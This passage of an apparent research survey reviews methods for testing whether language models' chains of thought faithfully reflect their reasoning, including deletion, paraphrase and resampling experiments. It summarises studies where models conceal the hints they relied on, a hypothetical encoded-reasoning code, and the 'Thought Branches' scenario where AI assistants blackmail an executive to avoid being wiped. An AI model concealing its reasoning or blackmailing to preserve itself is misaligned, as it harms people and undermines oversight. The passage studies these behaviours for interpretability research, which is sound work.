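| HARP, Gemini | 31.7 | 41.0 | 41.4 | 40.7 | 35.3 |
| MATH-500, gradients | 30.8 | 22.1 | 23.1 | 27.8 | 18.0 |
| MATH-500, random | 33.4 | 26.0 | 24.8 | 30.0 | 21.8 |
| MATH-500, Gemini | 42.5 | 31.4 | 35.0 | 41.6 | 34.1 |

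The gradient search, which Nikankin and colleagues call activation-based, kept between 18.0% and 30.8% of the prefix. This was only 1.7 to 4.0 percentage points less than random search kept in nine of the ten comparisons, and random search kept less in the tenth, OLMo on HARP. Most of the reduction therefore seems to come from checking each removal against the thresholds, regardless of the order in which removals are tried. Random search takes much longer because it has to consider every step.

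Gemini's judgements did worse than random order in all ten comparisons. In a separate test, Gemini judged whether individual steps were removable and was right at most about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A small classifier trained on the reasoning model's internal activations was right at least 80% of the time. The labels came from the gradient search, which might have given this classifier an advantage, but it did nearly as well on labels from the random search. So a step that looks important to a capable reader may be one the model doesn't need.

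These searches find steps that are enough when the model reads them again, but they don't show which steps it relied on when it first wrote the chain. Attainability reduces this problem by excluding selections that the model would have been unlikely to write, but even a plausible shorter chain differs from the one the model originally wrote.

### Influence and accurate description

Selecting words from the input as a rationale implies only that the prediction depended on them, and deleting them tests this. A chain of thought contains further claims, such as that 24% of 30% is 7.2% and that this is why the answer is D. Deleting it tests whether the text influenced the answer, which it could do even if its explanation is false or omits the main cause.

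Suppose a question mentions that a professor thinks the answer is C. The model writes an argument for C without mentioning the professor, then chooses C because the argument supports it. If the tester removes or alters the argument, the answer may well change, so the chain did influence it. But the chain doesn't show why the model chose to argue for C.

Researchers look for such cases with the *hint test*, in which they add a hint that changes the answer and check whether the chain mentions it. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) summarises two earlier studies of this kind. Turpin and colleagues found that models often relied on cues their chains left out, and Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models seldom mentioned hints that had clearly influenced them. A chain could leave out such a cue or hint and still have a high comprehensiveness score.

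A chain can also influence the answer through encoded reasoning, the failure that the paraphrase test is meant to detect. A model might write "clearly" only when discussing the option it is already likely to choose, then use that word to pick its answer. Deleting the sentence that contains "clearly" would change the answer, so the sentence would look like an important piece of reasoning.

The paraphrase test can catch this particular code, because rewording would probably replace "clearly". Lanham and colleagues found little sign of such codes, but their test can't exclude one that survives rewording. If the signal is which option the chain discusses first, a paraphrase that keeps the order will keep the signal too. (This limit follows from the design of the test, and both codes are hypothetical.)

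Paraphrasing doesn't help detect an explanation that misdescribes how the model reached its answer. The model might have chosen 7.2% by ruling out the other options as too large, then written the multiplication because that is how people explain such answers. Any good paraphrase would repeat the multiplication. Le and colleagues score paraphrases 0 on their scale because the model should keep its answer, but they warn that a model can behave consistently with its explanation while reaching the answer by a different internal route. They think detecting this requires looking inside the model.

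We can also test the content of an explanation by checking whether it helps someone predict what the model will do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) used other language models as the predictors. Seeing a model's explanations raised their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models the explanations corrected about a third of the predictors' mistakes. The conclusion was the same when the predictors saw chains of thought instead of explanations written for users.

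This is evidence that the explanations contain information about the model. An erasure test couldn't have provided it, because it doesn't check whether a chain's claims are true. It is weaker evidence about how the model reaches its decisions, since a rule such as "this model prefers cheaper options" can predict behaviour well without describing how the model compares the options.

### When models name input words

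The original metrics still work if the language model explains itself by naming parts of its input. For example, it might list "superb" and "wonderful" when asked why it called a review positive. A tester can then delete those words from the review, or keep only them, just as with a classifier. The model generates the explanation, but the words it lists are in the input, so the complement (the review without those words) exists again.

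Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, tried this with ChatGPT on 100 sentences from film reviews. In one version, ChatGPT scored the importance of every word and then classified the sentence. In the other, it classified first and explained afterwards. They compared its scores with those from LIME and *occlusion*, which scores each word by how much the prediction changes when that word alone is deleted.

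| Source of the word scores | Comprehensiveness ↑, explain first | Sufficiency ↓, explain first | Comprehensiveness ↑, classify first | Sufficiency ↓, classify first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| LIME | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| ChatGPT itself | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.22 |

ChatGPT's own explanations scored about as well as LIME's and took far less computation to produce. But the three methods tested often disagreed about which words mattered, so the similar scores may mean only that the metrics don't separate good explanations from bad ones. The comparison also had no baseline of randomly chosen words.

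Part of the difficulty was that Huang and colleagues couldn't see ChatGPT's internal probabilities and had to use the confidence it wrote down, which was usually a round number. When ChatGPT explained before classifying, deleting a single word left this number unchanged for 82.6% of words, compared with 54.5% when it classified first. ChatGPT gave a confidence of 0.9 for "One of the greatest family-oriented, fantasy-adventure movies ever" and still gave 0.8 when only "One of the, movies" was left.

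Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, avoided confidence scores by letting the model answer "unknown". They asked models to list the words needed to determine a text's sentiment, replaced those words with a redaction marker, and asked for the sentiment again in a new conversation. The explanation counted as faithful if the model could no longer classify the text. They also had models redact the text themselves, or edit it to change the prediction.

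They tested versions of Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral on sentiment, reading comprehension and textual entailment, and found no type of explanation that was reliable across all the models and tasks. On sentiment, edited texts were the most faithful explanations for Llama 2, lists of words for Mistral, and redactions for the larger Falcon model. The largest Llama 2 model's word lists were faithful on two of the four datasets. They point out that a failure is less informative than a success, because a different prompt might have produced a better explanation.

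Redacting too few words can also make a good explanation fail. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) asked the 7-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model to name the one word that mattered most to the sentiment of a tweet. Redacting that word changed the prediction only about 12% of the time. But even when they tried every word and chose the one whose redaction lowered the prediction's probability most, the prediction changed only 34% of the time, so the realistic target was nearer 34% than 100%.

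They then trained the model to name the words this search found, which raised its success rate on new texts to 30%. Hsia and colleagues' warning about optimising for a metric applies here, since the same kind of deletion produced both the training data and the score. However, training on one style of explanation also made the model better at others, such as editing a text to change the prediction.

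Stronger models may need less help. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.87 between a model's size and how often it could edit an input to change its own prediction. But some of the improvement may come from better writing rather than better self-knowledge, since any good writer can turn a positive review into a negative one.

Much newer models still have difficulty listing the most influential inputs. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake et al., 2026) tested eight Claude, GPT and Gemini configurations on two tasks. Four of the configurations were GPT-5.4 at different levels of reasoning effort. The models matched clients to financial advisors using 18 facts about each client, and rated the risk of prompts that contained three or four suspicious passages. Each time, they named the three features that they said had influenced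 them most.

If $M$ is the model, $y$ its original output, $x_{-f}$ the input with feature $f$ changed or removed, and $x_{+f}$ the input with only that feature kept, the scores over up to three trials are

$$\text{necessity}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[M(x_{-f}^{(t)}) \ne y\right]$$

$$\text{sufficiency}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[M(x_{+f}^{(t)}) = y\right]$$

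These measures closely resemble ERASER's metrics, but they count changed outputs instead of measuring drops in probability. "Only that feature" is not literal, because the input always included the list of advisors or the harmless part of the prompt as well.

| Measure | Advisors | Risky prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the model's ranking with necessity | 0.349 | 0.431 |
| Correlation of the model's ranking with sufficiency | 0.354 | 0.580 |
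| An unnamed feature beat a named one on necessity | 57.6% | 25.8% |
| An unnamed feature beat a named one on sufficiency | 58.1% | 8.9% |

The rankings contain some information, but in most advisor cases the models left out a feature that mattered more than one they named. This test is demanding because it compares the strongest of 15 unnamed facts with the weakest of the three named ones. The risky prompts were much easier in this respect because each had only three or four passages, so a model that named three could miss at most one.

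Pawar and colleagues also found that GPT-5.4 made fewer omissions at higher reasoning effort. On the advisor task, the share of responses that left out a more sufficient feature fell from 76% with no reasoning to 40% at the highest setting. The model's ranking of its three features didn't improve as consistently.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that existing faithfulness tests don't suit self-explanations at all. One reason it gives for doubting such explanations is that a model generates them the same way it generates predictions, with no special access to how it made a prediction. This is a good reason not to trust a list of words without testing it, but it doesn't invalidate the deletion test, which checks whether the words mattered, regardless of how the model chose them. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy note that a model could pass their test without any insight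 into itself if it imitated people well enough, both in classifying a text and in explaining the classification.

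## What happens when the steps depend on one another?

The words of a film review can work together as evidence, but none of them was calculated from another. The steps of a chain of thought often are, because the model reads everything it has written before it writes the next step. Yu and colleagues, in their work on causal sufficiency, express this by making the probability of each step conditional on the question and all the earlier steps:

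$$P(c \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(s_i \mid x, s_{<i})$$

A tester who deletes a step therefore has to decide what to do with the steps after it. Suppose a shop has 12 boxes of 8 pens, sells 20 pens, and wants to know what the rest are worth at £2 each. The model writes:

1. 12 × 8 = 96 pens.
2. 96 − 20 = 76 pens left.
3. 76 × £2 = £152.

If the tester deletes only step 1, its result, 96, still appears in step 2, and step 3 still gives the answer. If the tester deletes everything from step 1 onwards and lets the model continue, the model will probably start by multiplying 12 by 8 again. Either way, the answer stays at £152, so the multiplication looks unimportant.

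### Fixed and rewritten steps

In the fixed design, the effect of step $i$ is the step deletion score:

$$F_i = m(y \mid x, c) - m(y \mid x, c_{-i})$$

In the rewriting design, write $P(y \mid \cdot)$ for the share of continuations that end in answer $y$, and $t_i$ for a replacement that the model writes at position $i$ and that differs in meaning from $s_i$. The effect is

$$W_i = P(y \mid x, s_{\le i}) - P(y \mid x, s_{<i}, t_i)$$

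This compares continuations that begin after the original step with continuations that begin after the replacement. Neither formula says whether the content of $s_i$ comes back later. If $L_i$ is the fall when it never comes back, $r$ is the share of continuations in which it does, and its return fully restores the original accuracy, then

$$W_i = (1 - r)\,L_i$$

Suppose that permanently removing a step's content would cut accuracy from 0.90 to 0.30, so that $L_i$ is 0.60. If the model restates that content in 80% of continuations after the step is erased, accuracy is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.78. The tester sees a drop of only 0.12 and might call the step minor, even though accuracy is 0.30 when the model doesn't restate the content.

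A tester who knew $r$ could recover 0.60 by dividing 0.12 by 0.2, but the correction would be unreliable. Out of 100 continuations, only about 20 would lack the content, so the estimate of 0.30 would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points. Those 20 are also not a random sample. The model may have left the content out because it found a method that didn't need it, in which case accuracy among them would be higher than if the content were removed from all 100.

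### Deleting a step and keeping the rest

Basu and Chakraborty use the fixed design for their step-level score, necessity × (1 − sufficiency). The results below are from the 16-model version of their study. They split each response into sentences and drop any shorter than 15 characters. They then remove one sentence to test necessity, present one sentence alone to test sufficiency, and shuffle all the sentences three times per response. In their six-step example, two steps change the answer when removed individually and one step recovers it alone, so the score is 0.33 × 0.83 = 0.28.

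Here, a step that is sufficient by itself counts against the chain. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* similarly treats such a step as a shortcut. This is less convincing at the end of a chain, where a step should be sufficient if the earlier steps were successful.

The table gives some of the results on film-review sentiment (SST-2) and school maths (GSM8K). Necessity and sufficiency are percentages.

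| Model | Necessity, sentiment | Sufficiency, sentiment | Score, sentiment | Necessity, maths | Sufficiency, maths | Score, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.1 | 98.2 | 0.000 | 8.8 | 80.3 | 0.017 |
| Claude Opus 4.6-R | 14.8 | 91.4 | 0.013 | 4.8 | 88.7 | 0.005 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8 | 96.7 | 0.004 | 3.6 | 93.4 | 0.002 |
| Grok-4 reasoning | 1.4 | 96.8 | 0.000 | 15.7 | 83.1 | 0.027 |
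| MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.1 | 60.7 | 0.146 | 28.4 | 70.5 | 0.084 |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 6.4 | 68.0 | 0.020 | 88.7 | 11.1 | 0.789 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 39.8 | 44.3 | 0.222 | 91.3 | 5.7 | 0.861 |
| o4-mini | 88.3 | 1.6 | 0.869 | 87.5 | 1.7 | 0.860 |

Basu and Chakraborty conclude that most of these models write decorative reasoning, and that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks is what makes a model use its steps. The evidence for the second claim is partly circular, because xAI hasn't disclosed how it trained Grok-4's reasoning mode, and Basu and Chakraborty classify it as lacking this training based on how it behaved.

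On GSM8K, writing a chain raised DeepSeek-V3.2's accuracy by 55 percentage points, yet removing a single sentence changed its answer only 3.6% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty call this "scaffolding": the structure of the chain helps, but the content of particular steps is arbitrary. However, removing a sentence would also rarely change the answer if every step were a real calculation and later steps repeated the earlier results. Basu and Chakraborty also don't mention removing sentences that state the answer, so a sentence like "The answer is 18", which at 16 characters is just long enough to pass their length filter, may have stayed in the chain.

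They consider redundancy but reject it with an argument that gets an inequality backwards. If a model has $k$ independent routes to its answer, each enough by itself, they reason that removing one step can disrupt at most $1/k$ of them, so necessity is at most $1/k$. They then infer that GPT-5.4's necessity of 0.1% on sentiment would require at least 1,000 routes, which is absurd. But if necessity is at most $1/k$, then $k$ is at *most* 1,000, and two routes are enough to bring necessity down to zero, as "superb" and "excellent" did in the film review.

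One of their own experiments fits this reading. They wrote artificial problems of four kinds and measured necessity for four models. Sequential arithmetic, with three or four chained operations, is where steps depend on one another most. Necessity there was only 7% for Claude Opus and 18% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Both scored higher, at 35% and 28%, on reviews with conflicting cues, such as terrible acting and a beautiful story. In chained arithmetic each step passes its result to the next, while the praise and the criticism in a mixed review are separate pieces of evidence. (GPT-OSS-120B went the other way, at 43% for arithmetic and 30% for conflicting cues, and MiniMax was near 100% on both.)

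### How the edited chain gets back to the model

With an open model, a tester can put the edited chain where the model's own reasoning would go. Basu and Chakraborty reached these 16 models through interfaces that accept prompts and return text, so they pasted the remaining sentences into a new prompt. For sentiment, they asked whether the review was positive or negative "based on this reasoning", then gave the review and the sentences. The model therefore receives its earlier reasoning as user input, and may give it less weight than reasoning in its own output. They acknowledge that the main assumption behind their causal claims is that the model treats the two alike, and point out that shuffling the steps gave results consistent with deleting them.

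The question also stays in every prompt. Even the sufficiency probe includes the review, though it instructs the model to rely *only* on one sentence. GPT-5.4's 98.2% may therefore mean that it can tell a good review from a bad one, regardless of which sentence it is given.

The results for o4-mini are odd in the opposite direction. Sentiment has two possible answers here, so a model given a single sentence should match its original answer about half the time, even if it learned nothing from that sentence and ignored the review, but the reported figure is 1.6%. Shuffling the sentences changed 91% of o4-mini's answers. Basu and Chakraborty take these numbers as a sign of genuine sequential reasoning, but a failure to read the model's output would produce them too. If the program found no answer in a reply and counted that as a different answer, every sentence would look necessary and none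 sufficient.

This explanation is a guess, but the paper shows how large such errors can be. An early version of the program that extracted topic labels matched the wrong words in long replies, so Claude Opus appeared to have an accuracy of 27% and a necessity of 73% on news classification. After the correction, accuracy rose to 86% and necessity fell to 3.5%. A tester should check how often replies contain no readable answer before interpreting a high score.

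Basu and Chakraborty also propose using the test in training, by deleting a step at random and rewarding the model if its answer changes. Hsia and colleagues' warning about inflated scores applies here, since a model could earn this reward by answering erratically whenever a step is missing. Basu and Chakraborty tried the method on a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 200 maths problems, but didn't measure the step-level score after training.

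In *Decorative Chain-of-Thought*, Saffarini adds a useful check to this kind of test. His edits to the chains of eleven models include deleted steps, arithmetic errors, reversed logic and swapped facts. He counts a chain as decorative if the model keeps its answer but can repeat the corrupted reasoning when asked, which rules out that it missed the edit. About a fifth of trials met this definition. The pooled figure is hard to interpret for any one kind of edit, because a model that keeps its answer after a deletion may have found the missing result in another step, while one that keeps its answer after a false fact has either ignored the fact or rejected it.

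### Measuring confidence after a wrong step

Counting changed answers misses smaller effects, and Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measure the model's confidence instead. They work with *logits*, the raw numbers a model gives to each possible next token before converting them to probabilities. The margin, LD, is the gap between the highest logit for a correct answer and the highest for anything else:

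$$\text{LD} = \frac{\max_{a \in \text{correct}} \ell(a) - \max_{a \notin \text{correct}} \ell(a)}{S}$$

Here $\ell(a)$ is the logit of token $a$, and $S$ measures how widely the model's logits usually vary. Their score, *normalized logit difference decay* (NLDD), is the percentage of the margin that disappears when a step is wrong:

$$\text{NLDD} = 100 \times \frac{\text{LD}_\text{clean} - \text{LD}_\text{corrupt}}{|\text{LD}_\text{clean}|}$$

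If the margin falls from 4 to 1, NLDD is 75. If it falls to −1 instead, so that a wrong answer leads, NLDD is 125, and if it rises to 5, NLDD is −25. Dividing by the clean margin makes scores comparable across models. Ye and colleagues introduce $S$ for this purpose, but it appears in every term and cancels out. As with normalised comprehensiveness, when the clean margin is small, a slight change produces a huge score.

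To corrupt a step, they might change "15 × 2 = 30 eggs" to "15 × 2 = 32 eggs". They reject edits that change the length by more than two tokens or that are much less likely under the model than the original. Then they remove every later step and measure the margin immediately. This is closer to early answering with a false last step. It fits neither design because the later steps are neither kept nor rewritten by the model.

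The table gives average scores for three models on GSM8K and on PrOntoQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented creatures. Each task has 100 examples, and all three models were right at least 99% of the time with clean chains.

| Model | NLDD, GSM8K | NLDD, PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.7 | 20.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 96.1 | 84.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.5 | −52.5 |

(The paper's discussion swaps the Llama and DeepSeek figures for PrOntoQA, but both of its tables give them in this order.)

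Gemma became more confident of the right answer when its logic chain was wrong and incomplete. Ye and colleagues describe this as anti-faithful, and suggest that Gemma has already computed the answer and the chain interferes. The edits might also explain the result. They turn statements like "Every wumpus is a zumpus" into "No wumpus is a zumpus", and the puzzles have true-or-false answers. If the negation makes Gemma more likely to answer "False", its confidence in the right answer would rise whenever that answer is "False".

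They also look for the position where a wrong step does most damage, which they call the *reasoning horizon*, and place it consistently at 70–85% of the way through the chain. In their table, however, only three of the nine combinations of model and task have a horizon in that range, and two have it at the last step. They suggest that steps after the horizon could be pruned, but they acknowledge that when the chain is cut, a low score at step $k$ could mean either that the model relies little on that step or that steps 1 to $k-1$ were already enough. They say that replacing the step and keeping the rest could address this. However, that would bring back the problem of later steps that contain the result.

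### Letting the model write a different step

The rewriting design avoids leftover results by discarding everything after the edit. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) apply it in *Thought Branches* to a scenario in which an AI assistant reads a company's emails. The assistant learns that an executive plans to wipe it at 5 pm and is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose him. For each of four reasoning models, Macar and colleagues took 20 chains that ended in blackmail and had the model write the rest of the chain 100 times from each sentence. Another language model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

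Their first measure compares the outcomes with and without the original sentence $S_i$:

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{KL}\left[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid T_i \not\approx S_i) \parallel p(A_{S_i})\,\right]$$

Here $A_{S_i}$ is the outcome when the sentence is present, $A'_{S_i}$ is the outcome after resampling, $T_i$ is the sentence the model wrote in place of the original, and $\not\approx$ means two sentences differ in meaning. A separate model converts sentences into numerical representations, and a pair counts as different if the similarity of its representations is below the median. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become less alike.

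This is the rewriting effect $W_i$ in another form, so it has the same weakness when the content returns. The second measure, which they call counterfactual++ importance, uses only continuations in which it never does:

$$\text{importance}\text{++}(S_i) = D_{KL}\left[\,p(A'_{S_i} \mid \forall j \ge i: T_j \not\approx S_i) \parallel p(A_{S_i})\,\right]$$

The condition now covers every sentence from position $i$ to the end. In the invented example, if answers can only be right or wrong, the first measure would be 0.06 and the second 1.03. The gap between these values is much wider than the fivefold difference in accuracy because the divergence grows faster than the change in probability.

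To find such continuations, Macar and colleagues resample repeatedly:

1. Discard the chain from the target sentence onwards and let the model continue.
2. Look through the new text for the sentence closest in meaning to the target.
3. If it is similar enough, resample from there. Otherwise stop.

The content's *resilience* is the number of rounds it survives. In the pen example, 12 × 8 = 96 would probably be very resilient, since the model can hardly solve the problem without it.

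In the blackmail chains, sentences about self-preservation were the least resilient in all four models and usually disappeared after one to four rounds. All kinds of sentence had seemed about equally important on the first measure, but on the second, planning sentences stood out and those about self-preservation scored only about 0.001 to 0.003. A model that writes that it must survive at all costs can apparently still go on to blackmail when that statement is gone. Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and don't claim that it settles whether the models were trying to preserve themselves, because their method examines only the text.

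The second measure also has the selection problem described earlier, since the continuations without the content may differ from the others in other ways. It also relies on a similarity score that may miss restatements. For example, "That leaves 96 to start with" repeats the result of the multiplication in quite different words.

Another of their experiments shows how much the two designs' results can differ. They had the model Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job candidates, and measured how much each sentence changed the chance of a yes. 99% of the chains that contained "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a no, but writing the sentence barely changed the chance of a yes, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer. The remark that "the question is whether to interview" raised that chance by up to 7.5 percentage points, presumably because it made the model less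 likely to treat the decision as one about hiring. In the fixed design, "Therefore, the answer is no" would be the ideal shortcut step, sufficient by itself, and the remark about interviewing would look like filler.

### Edits the model would not have written

Resampling also takes the replacement step from the model itself. Macar and colleagues call an edit *on-policy* if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and *off-policy* otherwise. Handwritten mistakes are usually off-policy. A model's reaction to one may reflect the unfamiliar text more than the loss of the original step, much as a classifier may react to the gaps in a review instead of the missing words.

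They tested this by inserting sentences meant to discourage blackmail, such as expressions of doubt or questions about ethics. Some were handwritten, and others came from another model's chains or from the same model's chains in other contexts. For the on-policy version, they sampled many possible next sentences from the model and kept those that expressed the intended thought. They then checked whether each insertion affected the text just after it. The table gives the percentage of insertions that had no such effect, including results from a related whistleblowing scenario and competition maths.

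| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy, resampled | 11.4 | 7.1 | 32.3 |
| Handwritten | 24.5 | 14.0 | 9.2 |
| Same model, another context | 27.6 | 17.8 | 22.5 |
| Another model | 26.1 | 25.7 | 24.2 |

In the blackmail scenario, the models ignored off-policy sentences more than twice as often as on-policy ones. Most of the difference came from cases where the model acknowledged the sentence and carried on regardless. The models changed their plans at similar rates for all four sources, 62% to 67% of the time. But off-policy sentences barely changed how often the models chose blackmail, while some kinds of on-policy sentence eliminated it.

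The on-policy sentences may have worked better because they made more specific objections, and not only because they were more plausible. A resampled sentence fits its context, for example by describing the model's previous idea as speculative, whereas many of the handwritten ones would fit almost anywhere ("Actually, I'm not sure about this").

The order reverses for maths, where the models ignored 9.2% of handwritten sentences but 32.3% of resampled ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in maths depend less on context. Most chain-of-thought tests use problems with checkable answers, many of them mathematical, so the blackmail results are not enough to dismiss tests that relied on handwritten edits. But they are a reason for caution when the chain is about a decision.

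### Recovery after an edit

When the model writes the rest of the chain itself, it can also repair the damage. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, measured how often this happens in nine open-weight reasoning models, on 600 competition maths problems that all nine had solved. They edited each model's own chain at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, discarded what followed, and sampled eight continuations. A model counted as robust on a problem if at least five of the eight were correct.

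Two of the seven kinds of edit were meant to be harmless: a paraphrase of the chain so far and a correct next step written by another model. Two added noise, either random characters or a passage from Wikipedia. The other three were a wrong step, a false mathematical fact and the opening of an unrelated chain of thought. For nearly every kind of edit, the models recovered in most cases, though less reliably when the edit came early, and the smallest model did worst. In one example, after a passage about slavery was inserted in the middle of a problem about two-digit numbers, the model generated a statement that the passage was unrelated and then continued solving the problem. Results on science and logic problems were similar.

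The original adding-mistakes test, which is based only on the final answer, would have counted these unchanged answers as signs of post-hoc reasoning, although the models had noticed the edits and corrected them. Sentences expressing doubt, which made up 15% of the unedited chains, became much more common right after noise or false statements and returned to normal within about five sentences. Recovering from an inserted Wikipedia passage made the whole chain 53% to 665% longer on average, depending on the model.

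However, a longer chain is not a reliable sign of repair for every model. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote chains about five times as long even after a correct step from another model, which needed no repair.

The paraphrase did the most consistent harm to accuracy. Von Recum and colleagues attribute this to style, because their paraphrases removed expressions such as "wait" and "let me check". The models then continued in the same confident tone, expressing doubt about half as often as usual, and most wrote shorter chains. In the standard paraphrase test, a fall in accuracy suggests that the original wording carried hidden information. For a reasoning model, it may only mean that the new wording made the model check its work less. Von Recum and colleagues found further evidence that doubt helps when they added "Wait" after the edits on the logic problems. This raised the robustness rate by 20.5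 percentage points after an early switch to an unrelated chain, but by only about one point after a wrong step.

Recovery was nearly perfect partly because every model had already solved every problem, so it could often start again from the question. The researchers also had models continue one another's chains from 30% of the way through. At that stage, the outcome depended far more on which model was writing than on the text it had been given. QwQ-32B, one of the strongest models, was robust on 99.3% of problems when it continued its own chains and 97.1% when it continued the weakest model's. The weakest model was robust on 65.3% with its own chains and 67.1% with QwQ-32B's.

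### Questions and costs

The designs answer different questions about a step, so a low score from one isn't a failed replication of a high score from another.

| Design | Question about the step | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it and keep the rest | Does the model need this sentence to get the answer from the finished chain? | One short reply per step |
| Replace it and let the model continue | Would the outcome have differed if the model had written something else here? | Many new continuations per step |
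| Resample until the content stays away | Would the outcome have differed if this idea had never appeared? | The same, plus repeated rounds |

For a typical response of six steps, Basu and Chakraborty's three probes take 2 × 6 + 3 = 15 short replies, and they put the total cost at $1 to $2 per model and task. Ye and colleagues' score needs no new chain either, but it does need logits, which many commercial interfaces don't provide. Rewriting requires far more generated text. For a chain of 100 sentences with 20 tokens each, 100 continuations from every sentence require roughly 10 million new tokens. Macar and colleagues name this as their method's main limitation, and consider it better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model as it works. In the hiring experiment, they reduced the amount of text generated per chain by continuing only once from each sentence. They used 500 chains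 for each version of a résumé and averaged over sentences with similar meanings. These averages show the typical effect of a kind of sentence, but are of little use for judging any particular chain.

Running the deletion test first and resampling only the steps that score well on it would save compute, but it would discard steps like the multiplication in the television chain, which had almost no effect when deleted because the next step already stated its result. If the budget is limited, resampling a random selection of steps would be safer.

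## What if the model can reach the answer without the chain?

A model can take its answer from its chain even when it could reach the same answer without it. It could do so through the *direct path*, meaning any influence of the question on the answer that doesn't pass through the written chain. Deleting the chain then leaves the answer unchanged, and a tester who counts unchanged answers as a sign of post-hoc reasoning will wrongly conclude that the model ignored the chain.

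### Use and need

Suppose two models always follow their chains, and the chains are right 95% of the time. Without a chain, the weaker model is right 30% of the time and the stronger one 90%. Suppose also that errors with and without a chain are independent, and that two wrong answers to the same question never match. The answers with and without a chain then match only when both are right, which happens 0.95 × 0.30 = 28.5% of the time for the weaker model and 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5% for the stronger one.

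| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Follows its chain | Always | Always |
| Right with a chain | 95% | 95% |
| Right without a chain | 30% | 90% |
| Same answer with and without | 28.5% | 85.5% |
| Answer changes when the chain goes | 71.5% | 14.5% |

Removing the chain changes the weaker model's answers about five times as often as the stronger model's, although both models use their chains in exactly the same way. The difference comes entirely from how much each model needs a chain to reach the answer.

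Inserting a mistake into a chain can show whether a model uses the chain, even if the model doesn't need it. If a tester changes the 24% in the television chain to 20% and the rest of the chain then leads to 6%, a model that follows its chain will answer 6%, even if it could have reached 7.2% without the chain. Both invented models would change their answers every time.

An unchanged answer after a mistake in the chain is harder to interpret. A model that can reach the correct answer of 7.2% without the chain is better able to detect that 6% is wrong, so this ability can still affect the result. It helps to make every later step agree with the mistake and, as Zhao and colleagues did, to count only the answers that match it.

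In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, the model's high accuracy on ARC Easy without a chain could explain the tiny area over the curve for early answering. But it doesn't explain why the area for added mistakes was only 0.07, because a model that always followed its chain would have followed many of the mistakes too. Either the model ignored the mistakes or corrected them in the new ending, or many of them didn't matter to the conclusion.

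### Do larger models use their chains less?

Lanham and colleagues compared models ranging from 810 million to 175 billion parameters. On six of the eight tasks, all but AQuA and LogiQA, the chain changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than those of larger or smaller models. The smaller models gained little or no accuracy from writing a chain, so they probably could not use one well.

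Lanham and colleagues then varied the difficulty directly by asking the models to add 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers of two or three digits each. Answers with and without a chain matched more often for larger models and, at any given size, for easier sums. They conclude that models seem to produce faithful chains on a task only at a certain level of capability, and no higher. They suggest that someone who needs faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model.

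The invented example suggests another explanation. A sum has one correct answer, so if a model can already add two numbers without a chain, a correct chain will lead to the same answer. This measure counts a chain as faithful only when the answers with and without it differ, which requires a capable model to make an error in one of the two cases. The results therefore provide less evidence that larger models' chains are faithful, but they don't show that those chains are less faithful.

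One could compare models of different sizes at points in their training when they perform equally well, which would isolate the effect of size. But developers build larger models mainly to get better performance, so that effect may not matter much in practice. The measure also becomes noisier as accuracy approaches 100%, because few answers are left that a chain could change.

### Letter preferences and accuracy

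Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the model-size experiment with three families of openly available models: Llama 2, FLAN-T5 (with the related FLAN-UL2) and Pythia DPO. They used the same eight multiple-choice tasks and noticed that weak models often pick one answer letter more often than the others. A model that always picks B gives the same answer with or without a chain.

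To correct for this, they ask each question twice without a chain, shuffling the options the second time, and count how often the model picks the same letter. If $U$ is the share of questions on which the answers with and without a chain match, and $N$ is the share on which the letter stays the same after shuffling, the normalised score is

$$U_{\text{norm}} = \frac{U}{N}$$

For example, if a model's answers match 90% of the time and it keeps the same letter after 90% of shuffles, its normalised score is 1. If it keeps the letter after 30% of shuffles, the score is 3. The correction serves the same purpose as Carton and colleagues' adjustment for a classifier's default prediction.

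They also tried ordering the options differently with the chain than without it. The table shows the effect on ARC Easy. All figures are percentages, and the accuracies are for the original order.

| Model | Right without chain | Right with chain | Same answer, original order | Same answer, different orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia DPO 70M | 22.8 | 22.8 | 100.0 | 25.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 75.4 | 72.8 | 75.9 | 67.3 |
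| Llama 2 13B | 83.5 | 83.1 | 82.9 | 75.4 |
| Llama 2 70B | 92.4 | 91.8 | 91.9 | 89.2 |

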